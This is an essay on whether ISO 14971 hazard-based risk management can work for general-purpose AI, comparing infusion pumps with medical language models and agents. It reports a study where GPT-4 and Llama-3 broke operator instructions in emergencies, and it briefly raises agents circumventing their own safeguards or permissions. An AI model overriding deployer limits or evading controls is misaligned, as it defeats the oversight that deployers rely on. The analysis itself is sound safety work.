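# Where safety engineering by listing hazards stops working as AI systems become more general

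## How medical-device risk management works

Medical-device risk management is the procedure a manufacturer uses to work out how a device could hurt someone, reduce the danger, and decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. It applies to scalpels, implants and diagnostic software. The procedure comes from ISO 14971, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2000. The current, third edition is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025. According to the rationale annex of ISO (2019), manufacturers, regulators and health care providers had already accepted that no medical device could be absolutely safe. The standard therefore defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk.

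An infusion pump is a typical medical device. It delivers fluids or drugs into a patient's body in controlled amounts, and an experienced engineer can predict much of what might go wrong. Lawmakers and engineers now want to apply the same method to AI systems that people can use for almost any task. General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks and was not built for one stated use. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a browser or a command line. The question is whether a method that works for the pump can also work for these systems.

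The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, already borrows terms from medical-device risk management. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compares the Act's definitions with those of ISO 14971. The definitions of risk are almost word for word the same, but the Act defines foreseeable misuse more broadly, to include a system's interaction with other AI systems. ISO has been more cautious, and its draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices (ISO, 2026) leaves out large language models and generative AI. Whether the method works for AI depends on what each of its steps assumes.

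### The plan, the intended use and foreseeable misuse

The manufacturer first writes a risk management plan. The plan specifies the device and the stages of its life to be covered, who is responsible for what, how staff will check that safety measures work, and how the company will gather information once the device is on sale. It also contains the risk acceptability criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding which risks may remain. ISO (2020), in its guidance on applying the standard, warns that a team that has already seen the results of its risk assessment could let them influence the criteria.

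The manufacturer records everything it does under the plan in a risk management file. An auditor should be able to trace any hazard in the file through the analysis, the decision about its risk, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work, and the risk that remains.

The analysis starts from the intended use, which is what the manufacturer says the product is for. The statement of intended use covers such things as the medical condition, the patients, the users and the setting. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the intended use of pumps in general in one sentence, as delivering fluids to patients in a controlled way in health care facilities. The manufacturer of a particular pump would add much more, including whether the patients are newborns or adults.

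The manufacturer also has to record reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use it did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour. This includes both slips of the hand and deliberate shortcuts. ISO gives the example of a device that is safe to use only once. The maker prints a warning against reuse, and usability tests show that users know the correct use and understand the risk, but that some are likely to reuse the device anyway. Because the maker can now foresee the reuse, it should include the risks in its analysis, and it may need a remedy other than a better label.

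### Hazards and hazardous situations

The next step depends mainly on three terms. Harm is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. High voltage inside a machine is a hazard for as long as the machine is plugged in, but it hurts nobody until a sequence of events exposes someone to it. Analysts have some choice about where the hazardous situation begins. ISO allows them to place it either when somebody leaves the cover off a live terminal or when somebody touches the terminal.

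The manufacturer then lists the known and foreseeable hazards, based on the device's intended use, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that affect its safety, such as the accuracy of a pump's flow rate. The list has to cover normal operation as well as faults, because some devices are dangerous even when they work correctly, such as a defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock in normal use. As a starting point, ISO provides tables of example hazards, including leakage current, gamma rays, latex, prions and mistaken patient identity. It describes these tables as non-exhaustive.

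For an infusion pump one entry on the list is air in the line. In its pump guidance the FDA gives four potential causes:

- A user has primed the tubing (filled it with fluid before connecting the patient) incorrectly or incompletely.
- The delivery path is broken, loose or unsealed.
- The pump cannot release gas or air.
- Someone has set the pump up with an incompatible infusion set.

The hazard here is the air. The hazardous situation is a running pump pushing that air towards the vein of a connected patient. The harm is an air embolism, a bubble that blocks a blood vessel and can kill. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reported the regulator's warning about air embolism from pumps, fluid warmers and rapid infusers.

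Engineers have several established techniques for finding hazards and their causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part or function of a design could fail to do what its specification requires (its failure modes) and trace the effects up to the whole device. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as air reaching a vein, and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow or setting in the design and considers what would follow. For example, applying "reverse" to the flow in a pump reveals a hazard on the FDA's list, in which a pump positioned well below the infusion site siphons fluid the wrong way.

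Each technique has limits. In *Probability of Occurrence*, a discussion among device-safety practitioners, Bills (2023) pointed out that FMEA finds hazards caused by single faults, whereas ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to identify hazards that arise in normal operation. FMEA also needs a fairly finished design, so a company that relies on it alone discovers problems late, when changes cost most. ISO expects that manufacturers will often need more than one technique.

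Much of this work carries over from one infusion pump to the next, but only because pumps are so similar and do the same task. In *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0*, Arney, Jetley and colleagues wrote a hazard analysis for a generic pump and used it as the starting point for formal models of such systems.

### Estimating the risk of air in the line

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer estimates both for every hazardous situation on its list. These estimates can be based on field data from similar devices, usability tests, clinical studies, simulations or expert opinion, and may be numbers or categories such as "remote".

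ISO divides the probability into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. The probability of harm, P, is their product:

P = P1 × P2

P1 may depend on several events. ISO's guidance gives the example of an insulated wire inside an electrical device. The insulation cracks and exposes the wire, the user switches the device on, the exposed wire carries line voltage, and the user opens the protective cover. If these events are independent, P1 is the product of their probabilities, so it can be very small even when none of the events is especially rare.

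The same arithmetic applies to air in the line, here with invented numbers. Suppose air moves towards a patient's vein once in every 10,000 uses of a pump (P1), and one in 100 of these events seriously injures the patient (P2). The probability of serious injury is then 1 in a million per use. If hospitals use this pump model 2 million times a year, air will move towards a vein about 200 times and seriously injure about 2 patients.

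Now the manufacturer adds a sensor that detects 99% of the bubbles and stops the pump. Dangerous events fall from 200 a year to 2, and expected harm falls from 2 patients a year to 0.02, or one patient every fifty years.

That last figure is correct only if the sensor fails independently of whatever let the air in. ISO gives an example, also involving an infusion pump, in which the failures are not independent. A patient carrying a static charge touches the pump, and the discharge disables both the pump and its alarms, so a patient with high blood sugar gets no insulin and nobody is warned. If one bubble in twenty arises under conditions that also disable the sensor, expected harm is about 0.12 patients a year, six times the earlier figure, even though the sensor works as well as before for all other bubbles.

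Some practitioners are wary of P1 and P2. Bills described the split as an educational tool for explaining why the probability of a failure differs from the probability of harm, and ISO does not require it. In the same discussion, Dan O'Leary said that both numbers are hard to estimate and that each should be a statistical distribution. He advised manufacturers to estimate P directly, as a range that typically spans a factor of ten. The pump example supports his concern, because if P1 and P2 could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.02 to 200 injuries a year, instead of the estimated 2.

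The quality of the estimate also depends on the kind of fault. Random faults have physical or chemical causes, such as corrosion and wear, and engineers can often estimate their probability. Systematic faults come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. One of ISO's examples is a database whose programmers did not plan for it becoming full. Such a fault appears only when a particular combination of inputs occurs, but then it appears every time. No agreed method exists for calculating how often that will happen, so ISO advises manufacturers to focus on preventing systematic faults. When a manufacturer cannot estimate a probability, it lists the possible consequences and can judge the risk on severity alone.

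### Evaluating and controlling the risk

In risk evaluation, the manufacturer compares each estimate with the criteria in the plan. ISO sets no acceptable level of risk, because devices and the societies that use them differ too much for a single figure. Suppose the pump's manufacturer has decided, again with an invented number, to tolerate at most 0.04 serious injuries a year from air in the line. Without a sensor, the estimate is 2 a year, which is above the limit. An independent sensor lowers it to 0.02, which is acceptable. If static or some other common cause can disable the sensor along with the pump, the estimate is 0.12, which is above the limit again.

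When a risk is too high the manufacturer has three kinds of measure available, and it must consider them in a fixed order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design and manufacture. For the pump, this might be a connector that physically cannot take an incompatible infusion set.
2. Protective measures in the device or in the manufacturing process, such as the bubble sensor and its alarm.
3. Information for safety, such as priming instructions, and training where appropriate.

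The order reflects experience. A property of the design is likely to keep working, but guards and alarms can fail, or people can defeat them, and users may not follow a written warning.

The manufacturer then has to verify that every measure is present in the finished design and that it reduces the risk. It must also look for new risks that the measure introduces. A bubble sensor can raise false alarms, and a sensor that stops the pump will sometimes interrupt a drug the patient urgently needs. The manufacturer estimates and evaluates any new risk in the same way as the original one.

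Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put its risk controls in place. If it still exceeds the criteria for acceptable risk and further reduction is impracticable, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the medical benefit of the intended use outweighs it. Some life-supporting devices can reach patients only this way. Commercial advantage does not count as a benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its intended use. Before release, the manufacturer also evaluates all the residual risks together, because each can be acceptable on its own while the device as a whole is too dangerous.

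### After the device goes on sale

After releasing a device, the manufacturer must keep collecting information from users, service staff, suppliers and public sources, and check whether it reveals a previously unrecognised hazard or a risk that is no longer acceptable. If it does, the manufacturer reopens the risk management file and may have to act on devices already in hospitals. ISO's reason for requiring this is that no amount of modelling can replace the experience of real people using the real device.

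According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009. A report does not establish that the pump was at fault, but there were far too many reports to conclude that listing hazards had made the pumps safe.

A recent recall shows how the correction loop works. On April 29, 2026, the manufacturer ICU Medical began recalling one of its pumps. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026), the pump may, under certain conditions, fail to warn a clinician that a setting has crossed a soft limit, a threshold that staff can override after seeing the alert. The patient could then receive too much or too little of a drug. The FDA attributed the problem to a software design change. This systematic fault disabled a protective measure and reached the market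 despite the analysis before release, but the manufacturer could still identify it, trace it to a cause and act on every affected unit.

The method works for pumps, although it does not identify every hazard in advance. It gives the manufacturer a mostly correct list of hazards, controls whose effects can be measured, and a way to add hazards that experience reveals.

### Five assumptions behind the method

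The steps in ISO 14971 depend on five assumptions that are roughly true of an infusion pump. The standard does not list these assumptions, and in places it allows for them to fail.

1. The use has bounds. The manufacturer can write down what the pump does, for whom, and where, and the search for hazards starts from that statement. If the statement could be "almost anything", the search would have no starting point.

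2. People can list the hazards. The file traces every identified hazard to its end, and the final check on completeness covers identified hazardous situations only. A hazard that nobody thought of therefore passes through every step unexamined. The FDA recommends that pump makers submit a separate argument that their hazard analysis is complete, which assumes that such an argument is possible.

3. Harm comes from departures from a specification. ISO 14971 relies on this less than its neighbours do, since it counts the hazards of normal operation, but FMEA depends on it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, found it in a stronger form in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. A hazard there is a potential source of harm from malfunction, and they argue that the approach implicitly treats a system that perfectly carries out its design intent as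 safe.

4. The manufacturer can estimate the risk. For pumps there are decades of similar devices, large numbers of similar uses, and incident reports to draw on. Where the numbers run out, ISO allows a judgement on severity alone, but a manufacturer that had to do this for most of its list would have little basis for deciding which risks to reduce first.

5. The source of the hazard does not respond to the controls. The sensor's 99% stays at 99% because bubbles do not learn where the sensor is. People do respond to controls, by ignoring labels and defeating guards, and the standard deals with them under foreseeable misuse and security. It has no corresponding step for a device that looks for a way around its own safeguards.

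## Intended use as the boundary of the analysis

A device's intended use determines which hazards its manufacturer has to look for. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the manufacturer needs to limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who did not know where the robot would be used would have to prepare for both settings and any others where someone might put it.

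Some car-safety standards allow engineers to analyse a component before they know how a vehicle will use it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysts had to cover every possible arrangement, such as a motor on each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### What a use specification contains

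A use specification is a written statement of a device's purpose, patients, users, setting and way of working. Manufacturers write one under IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the usability of medical devices, which lists six items to include. The table below fills in these items for an imaginary infusion pump and a general-purpose chatbot.

| Item | Infusion pump for newborns | General-purpose chatbot |
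|---|---|---|
| Medical indication | Need for fluids or drugs at a controlled rate | None stated |
| Patient population | Newborns in intensive care | Anyone |
| Part of the body or type of tissue | A vein | Any, or none |
| User profile | Nurses with training on the pump | Anyone with an account |
| Use environment | A neonatal intensive care unit | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Operating principle | A motor pushes a syringe plunger at a set speed | A language model generates a reply to text or images |

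An analyst can use each entry for the pump to find hazards. Newborns weigh very little, so a small error in volume is a large error in dose. Nurses in intensive care hear many alarms and may miss one. The chatbot's entries are also accurate, but only the last one narrows the search for hazards, and it describes how the system works, not what people will do with it.

### Foreseeable misuse and operational design domains

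The analysis covers hazards from the intended use and from any misuse the manufacturer can foresee. For example, nurses may use the newborn pump on a two-year-old when no other pump is free, and the manufacturer has to analyse that risk too.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the specified set of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated system to work safely. The term comes from self-driving cars, where the conditions include the type of road, the speed limit and the weather. An ODD resembles the "use environment" in a use specification, but it need not mention purpose, so a robotaxi can have the same ODD whether its passenger is going to work or to commit a crime.

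Koopman and Widen compare self-driving cars with aircraft, whose designers can rely on the pilot not to fly in extreme weather. A car without a driver has to enforce its own limits. It must refuse to start a trip outside its operational design domain, and it must respond safely if conditions change on the way, such as when it starts to pour despite a sunny forecast. They extend this duty to misuse. If a driving feature is intended only for limited-access highways, the car should stop its owner from turning it on where there is cross-traffic.

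Most medical devices are like the aircraft in this comparison, because a trained clinician decides whether the device suits the patient. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no such training and may not have read the terms of use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, recommends in *Autonomous systems* that autonomous devices check for themselves whether the manufacturer's assumptions hold.

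That check is hard for a system that relies on machine learning. Koopman and Widen point out that a car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person if its training images contain too few people in yellow clothing. The car then cannot detect that it has met something outside its competence. Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that these descriptions rest on human understanding of how conditions vary. Engineers can list rain, fog and speed for a road and fit sensors to measure them, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a person might phrase a medical question.

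### A lung-cancer assistant that answers other questions

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical device. The device falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which requires a risk-management process much like that of ISO 14971.

The device is an assistant for general practitioners that runs on a language model its manufacturer fine-tuned on medical data. During a consultation, the doctor uploads the patient's records and chest X-ray and types a question. The manufacturer intends the assistant to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of the disease. The manufacturer excludes emergency care and any use that replaces the doctor's decisions about next steps, such as ordering a CT scan.

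One doctor asks the assistant to examine an X-ray and report any suspected lung cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, a pocket of pus in the lung, from the patient's notes. Software that could only score X-rays for cancer could not accept the second request, but the assistant, a language model, answers it and may also distinguish between cancer, an abscess and empyema, which is pus between the lung and the chest wall. Onitiu and colleagues conclude that the system has a new intended use, covering patients with any kind of lung disease.

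In ISO's terms, the intended use is still whatever the manufacturer stated, and the second doctor's request falls outside it. But the manufacturer could easily have predicted the request, because a doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray wants to know what it is. The request is therefore foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer has to analyse its risks. These include new risks, such as false reassurance about an abscess delaying antibiotics, which an analysis of missed cancers would not cover. The same reasoning applies to questions about pneumonia, tuberculosis or a broken rib at the edge of the image. Although the manufacturer wrote a narrow intended use, foreseeable misuse widens the analysis to almost anything a doctor might ask about a chest.

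The doctor's expectations add to the problem. A doctor who asks about an abscess probably already suspects one, and the model bases its reply on the question and the notes. If the doctor has left out an important symptom, the reply may confirm a wrong guess.

Onitiu and colleagues also worry that the model will learn to recognise new diseases or groups of patients after its release. But its parameters stay fixed unless the manufacturer retrains it, so a doctor who finds that it will discuss tuberculosis has discovered an ability it already had. This is worse for the manufacturer in one respect, because companies have procedures for reviewing changes to a device, and here the company has made no change that would prompt a review.

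### Working backward from what the model can do

Onitiu and colleagues call the usual order of work, which starts from the intended use, "forward-walking". They propose that makers of medical language models walk backward instead, by exploring what the model can do in a type of task, such as answering medical questions, and working out which intended uses it could support. The manufacturer examines three things along the way:

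- Task-specific options. Which questions can the model handle, how do users need to phrase them, and what clinical need would the answers meet?
- Trade-offs. Which risks can further training and better instructions reduce, and for which tasks are the remaining risks tolerable?
- Inherent risks at scale. Some errors, such as invented symptoms, will persist whatever the manufacturer does, so it has to monitor for them in use. One option is a separate system that checks the model's factual statements as it produces them.

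The paper does not report a trial of this method, but it can be applied to the lung assistant. Suppose the manufacturer puts 500 varied questions about chest X-rays to the model and finds that it does well on cancer, fairly well on abscesses and badly on empyema. The manufacturer could then add abscesses to the intended use and gather clinical evidence for them, or keep to cancer and block everything else. It would also know to worry most about misuse for empyema, because a confident wrong answer there is more dangerous than a refusal. If it had started from the words "lung cancer", it might never have tested empyema.

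But backward-walking does not supply a boundary. Somebody had to choose those 500 questions, and a manufacturer with no use in mind would have no reason to limit them to chests. Onitiu and colleagues partly accept this, since they assume that the manufacturer begins with a rough idea of the intended use and present their method as an addition to the existing process. The method also depends heavily on wording. If the model is reliable only when doctors phrase their questions in a certain way, the manufacturer is relying on instructions to users, the kind of control that ISO ranks last.

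The method is also limited to models that someone has adapted for medicine. The manufacturer of the lung assistant would probably have bought or downloaded the underlying general model from another company, and it cannot estimate the risks well without information from that company. Onitiu and colleagues therefore call for new documentation requirements on suppliers. If a company claims no medical purpose for its product, EU device law may not require it to analyse the risks in either direction.

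### Medical advice from something that is not a medical device

The US legal definition of a medical device includes products intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A maker's claims are usually the main evidence of its intent. Two chatbots could run on the same model and give the same advice about a rash, but only the one sold as a tool for diagnosing rashes would clearly be a device.

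This matters because many people ask general chatbots for medical advice. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions (KALW, 2026). In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records and wellness apps. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026), the product helps users analyse test results and prepare for appointments but does not give formal diagnoses. OpenAI states that it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment.

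In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not settle the product's intended use, because the FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about how customers use it. People will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to avoid a visit to the doctor. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI has done nothing to prevent this use, it is part of the design.

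Knowing that people use a product for medical purposes cannot be enough by itself to make it a medical device, or search engines would be medical devices too. Martin and Peile partly answer this objection by arguing that a chatbot with access to someone's records tailors its reply to that person, whereas a medical website shows every reader the same page. That makes their case stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot.

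Under ISO 14971, asking a chatbot for a diagnosis when its maker has ruled out that use is clearly foreseeable misuse. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. A medical device manufacturer would have to analyse misuse this common. But this duty applies only to devices, and whether a product is a device depends largely on the use its maker claims for it. A company can therefore exclude the most predictable misuse of its product from the analysis by disclaiming that use.

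### Telling a model not to act as a device

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep general models from giving advice that would make them medical devices. Under the FDA guidance they used, software that supports clinicians' decisions counted as a device if it gave a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if the clinician could not independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software for emergencies also counted as a device, because clinicians have no time for such a review.

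They tested 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. In an opening prompt, they told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore support clinicians' judgement without directing it. They also warned it against giving directives in time-critical cases. They then sent each model a question about preventive care, a question about an emergency, and a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each type of request. They then repeated everything with a longer prompt that included 48 examples of device and non-device advice from the FDA's guidance.

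On preventive care both models stayed within the rules in their final answers, although Llama-3 sometimes began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The other requests produced these rates of device-like advice:

| Request and opening prompt | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
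| Intern's plea, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The models kept to their limits when there was little reason to break them, but often broke them in an emergency. The 48 examples made no overall difference to the emergency results. Five scenarios are too few to conclude much from the variation in the last two rows.

Weissman and colleagues' table of selected recommendations lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding and does nothing for an overdose, so their judgment that all the advice was clinically appropriate is hard to accept. GPT-4 gave much better advice on the overdose, recommending calling the emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. This advice broke GPT-4's instructions, but a model that obeyed them would have been less useful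 to someone with the patient.

Both models are now old, and Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of prompting might have worked better. Their study is good evidence against relying on a written instruction to keep a model within an intended use. They did not test stronger controls, and they call for new methods that would hold a model to an approved purpose without making it inflexible.

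### How regulators treat chatbots now

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its approach to health software. *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted then-commissioner Marty Makary as promising that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation. They must not market it as medical-grade. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, by the consultancy Innolitics, says the agency also became more open to software that recommends a treatment plan if a physician reviews it. Some of the answers that Weissman and colleagues classed as device-like might therefore go unregulated today.

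In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The law firm Covington noted in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA had not explained which functions of generative AI count as devices. The agency acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside its oversight, and that some agents may as well. If a product is a device, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product and not just the general model inside it.

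The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to apply the new framework to tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device. For now, a general chatbot whose maker disclaims diagnosis and treatment remains outside device regulation in practice.

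EU law produces a similar result. According to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning et al., 2025), the status of a large language model under the MDR is unclear unless it has a clear medical purpose. The AI Act covers general models, but imposes substantial duties only on those it classes as high-risk or as posing a systemic risk. An application with a medical purpose, however, qualifies as a medical device even if it runs on a general model, and unless it belongs to the lowest risk class, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

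Regulators can also disagree about the same product. Ong and colleagues judged that software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note would not be a device in the United States, probably would be in the United Kingdom and possibly would be in the EU. To write the note, the software has to select what is medically important, and the next doctor may act on its selection. Ong and colleagues add that nobody can readily track the use of language models outside their approved purposes, so manufacturers don't get the reports they would need to correct an incomplete analysis.

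### Giving a general model a specific job

If a general model has no intended use, its developer or a customer could give it one. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argues for this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model apart from a particular use, because it has too many applications. Aviation authorities, similarly, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

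Khlaaf proposes extending the ODD from self-driving cars to AI in general. The developer or an auditor would describe a system under five headings: its application, the people involved, the routes through which harm could occur (such as training data or the user interface), the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. A company that wanted to use one model in several fields would do a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

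Khlaaf's headings are broader than those of IEC 62366-1 and include people whom a use specification can miss, such as those whose data went into the model, but they are much less detailed. "Human health" is a single entry among her 17 example applications, and it would cover the lung assistant, a diet planner and a suicide helpline. Khlaaf presents the list as a baseline and expects users to refine it. Most of the useful analysis would happen during that refinement, because a category as wide as human health does not identify any particular hazard.

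Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that analysts can predict many of the hazards of a single-function system from its function and surroundings. For a general model, analysts would have to consider every function that anyone might ask it to perform, in every setting. Giving a system a specific job can also let designers remove hazards. An AI medical adviser does not need to obtain instructions for making chemical weapons from its underlying model, so its designers can and should make that impossible.

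Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for hazards by imagining a person who does the same job badly or maliciously. A bad doctor overlooks a tumour, or gives in to a patient who insists on antibiotics. A bad secretary books the wrong flight, shows a confidential letter to a visitor or pays a fraudulent invoice. The exercise is productive for both a medical adviser and an office agent, but it would be hard to begin without knowing the job. It will also miss errors that people rarely make. Bloomfield and Rushby mention Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which can add phrases to its transcriptions and so put the wrong drugs on a patient's list. They accept that analysts may need new methods for such cases.

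### Written limits and enforced limits

A specific job makes hazards predictable only if the system keeps to that job. Developers can state this limit in a manual, the terms of use or the instructions they give the model, but they then depend on the user or the model to comply. They can also enforce the limit by withholding permissions, restricting the tools the system can use, or allowing only certain outputs. Enforcement doesn't depend on compliance, but it does require the mechanism to work.

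If the lung assistant's limit is a written one, the manual and the model's instructions state that the tool is for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85. A doctor can still type the question about an abscess, and the emergency results of Weissman and colleagues suggest that the model may well answer it.

If the software enforced the limit, the doctor would have nowhere to type. The software would read the patient's age from the record and reject anyone outside the range. It would send the X-ray to the model with a fixed question and display one of three results: "refer", "no suspected cancer" or "unable to assess". The results could still be wrong, but the errors would be easier to count, and the manufacturer could list the hazards much as a pump maker does. The model might miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, or the doctor might upload the wrong patient's X-ray. The doctor might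 also treat "no suspected cancer" as proof that the lungs are healthy, a foreseeable misuse that usability tests can measure.

An adviser that converses freely with patients is harder to confine to its intended use. The developer could add a filter to block questions outside that use, but a filter that can classify questions by meaning is usually another machine-learning system, with errors of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where a simple, well-tested guard gives little assurance if it relies on the car's AI to detect what is on the road.

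A product can use a language model and still have a narrow intended use. In June 2026 UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its product, which it calls the first software device to use language models that talk to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* reports that a physician defines all the insulin-dosing instructions, and that the FDA cleared the product as substantially equivalent to a 2019 insulin-dose calculator that holds no conversations. The model therefore does not make the most dangerous decision, which is how much insulin to give. The conversation could still go wrong, for instance if the model misunderstood a blood-sugar reading, but the manufacturer can organise its analysis around a specific set of doses and readings.

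Permissions can enforce more of the limits on an office agent's use. Suppose a company wants an agent to arrange business travel. It could instruct the agent to book only travel, spend no more than $2,000 a trip and contact nobody outside the company. To enforce these limits, it could give the agent a payment card with a $2,000 ceiling, access to a single booking site, read-only access to the calendar, and the ability to draft messages but not send them. The agent could still book the wrong dates or enter someone's passport number in the wrong place, but it could not empty the company's account or write to its clients unless it found a way around its permissions.

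These limits apply to actions, and one action can serve many purposes. Suppose the company lets the agent send email without approval. The agent can now send an itinerary, a libelous message or an acceptance of a contract, and a mail server will deliver any of them. A web browser lets the agent do more, and a command line lets it do almost anything a computer can do. The agent's job is still business travel, but the hazards now depend much more on its tools than on its job description.

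Restricting permissions would prevent much less harm from the medical adviser, because it can hurt patients without tools if they believe what it writes. Its developer has to constrain the answers themselves, and those limits interfere most with what users want.

### The cost of a tight boundary

The main objection to tight boundaries is that people choose general systems because they are general. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in the magazine Reason, takes this side, arguing that consumers want direct access to diagnostic information and can already upload their laboratory results to ChatGPT. It quotes an estimate that widespread AI adoption could cut US health spending by $200 billion to $360 billion a year. That figure only weakly supports the objection, because it covers all AI adoption, including narrow tools that would fit within a use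 specification.

Demand for ChatGPT is better evidence, since 230 million people ask it about their health each week and evidently find it useful, whatever its terms of use. Narrow tools also cannot simply replace it, because a patient with a cough does not know whether to consult a lung-cancer assistant or an abscess assistant. Choosing correctly would already require a diagnosis. A general practitioner has the same difficulty at the start of a consultation. Restricting the lung assistant to fixed questions makes it easy to analyse, but removes most of what distinguished it from an ordinary image classifier.

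Khlaaf's approach is a partial answer, because it places the boundary around each product and leaves the underlying model general. A company could sell a lung assistant, a travel agent and a legal researcher that all run on one model, and assess the risks of each. This works for uses that are common or valuable enough to justify the expense. It doesn't cover occasional, unplanned uses, which for many people are the reason to have a general assistant.

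Weissman and colleagues raise the possibility of authorising "generalized" decision support that is not tied to any one medical indication. They add that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad purpose.

Some limits take away nothing a patient needs, such as preventing a medical adviser from explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Limiting which medical questions it can answer does make it less useful, and may not prevent the harm. If the lung assistant refuses to discuss an abscess, the doctor can ask a general chatbot, whose maker has no duty under device law to analyse what happens next.

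## Whether a list of hazards can be complete

Once a manufacturer has decided what its product is for, it has to list the ways the product could hurt someone. The list is complete if each of these, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, falls under at least one item. This is easy to achieve if the items are broad enough. A list whose only item is "someone gets hurt" is complete for any product, but it wouldn't help an engineer make the product safer.

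A category list names broad types of hazard or error, such as "air in the line" or "wrong advice". A scenario list describes particular sequences of events, each with a cause that a control can address. In one scenario for the infusion pump, a nurse attaches an incompatible infusion set and air enters at the loose joint. A connector that rejects such sets would prevent this. In one scenario for the lung-cancer assistant, a doctor leaves a fever out of the notes, the assistant finds no sign of an abscess, and the patient goes without antibiotics. The software could prevent this by asking for the patient's temperature before it answers. "Wrong advice" covers this scenario and thousands of others, but an engineer with only the category would have no particular reason to think of temperature.

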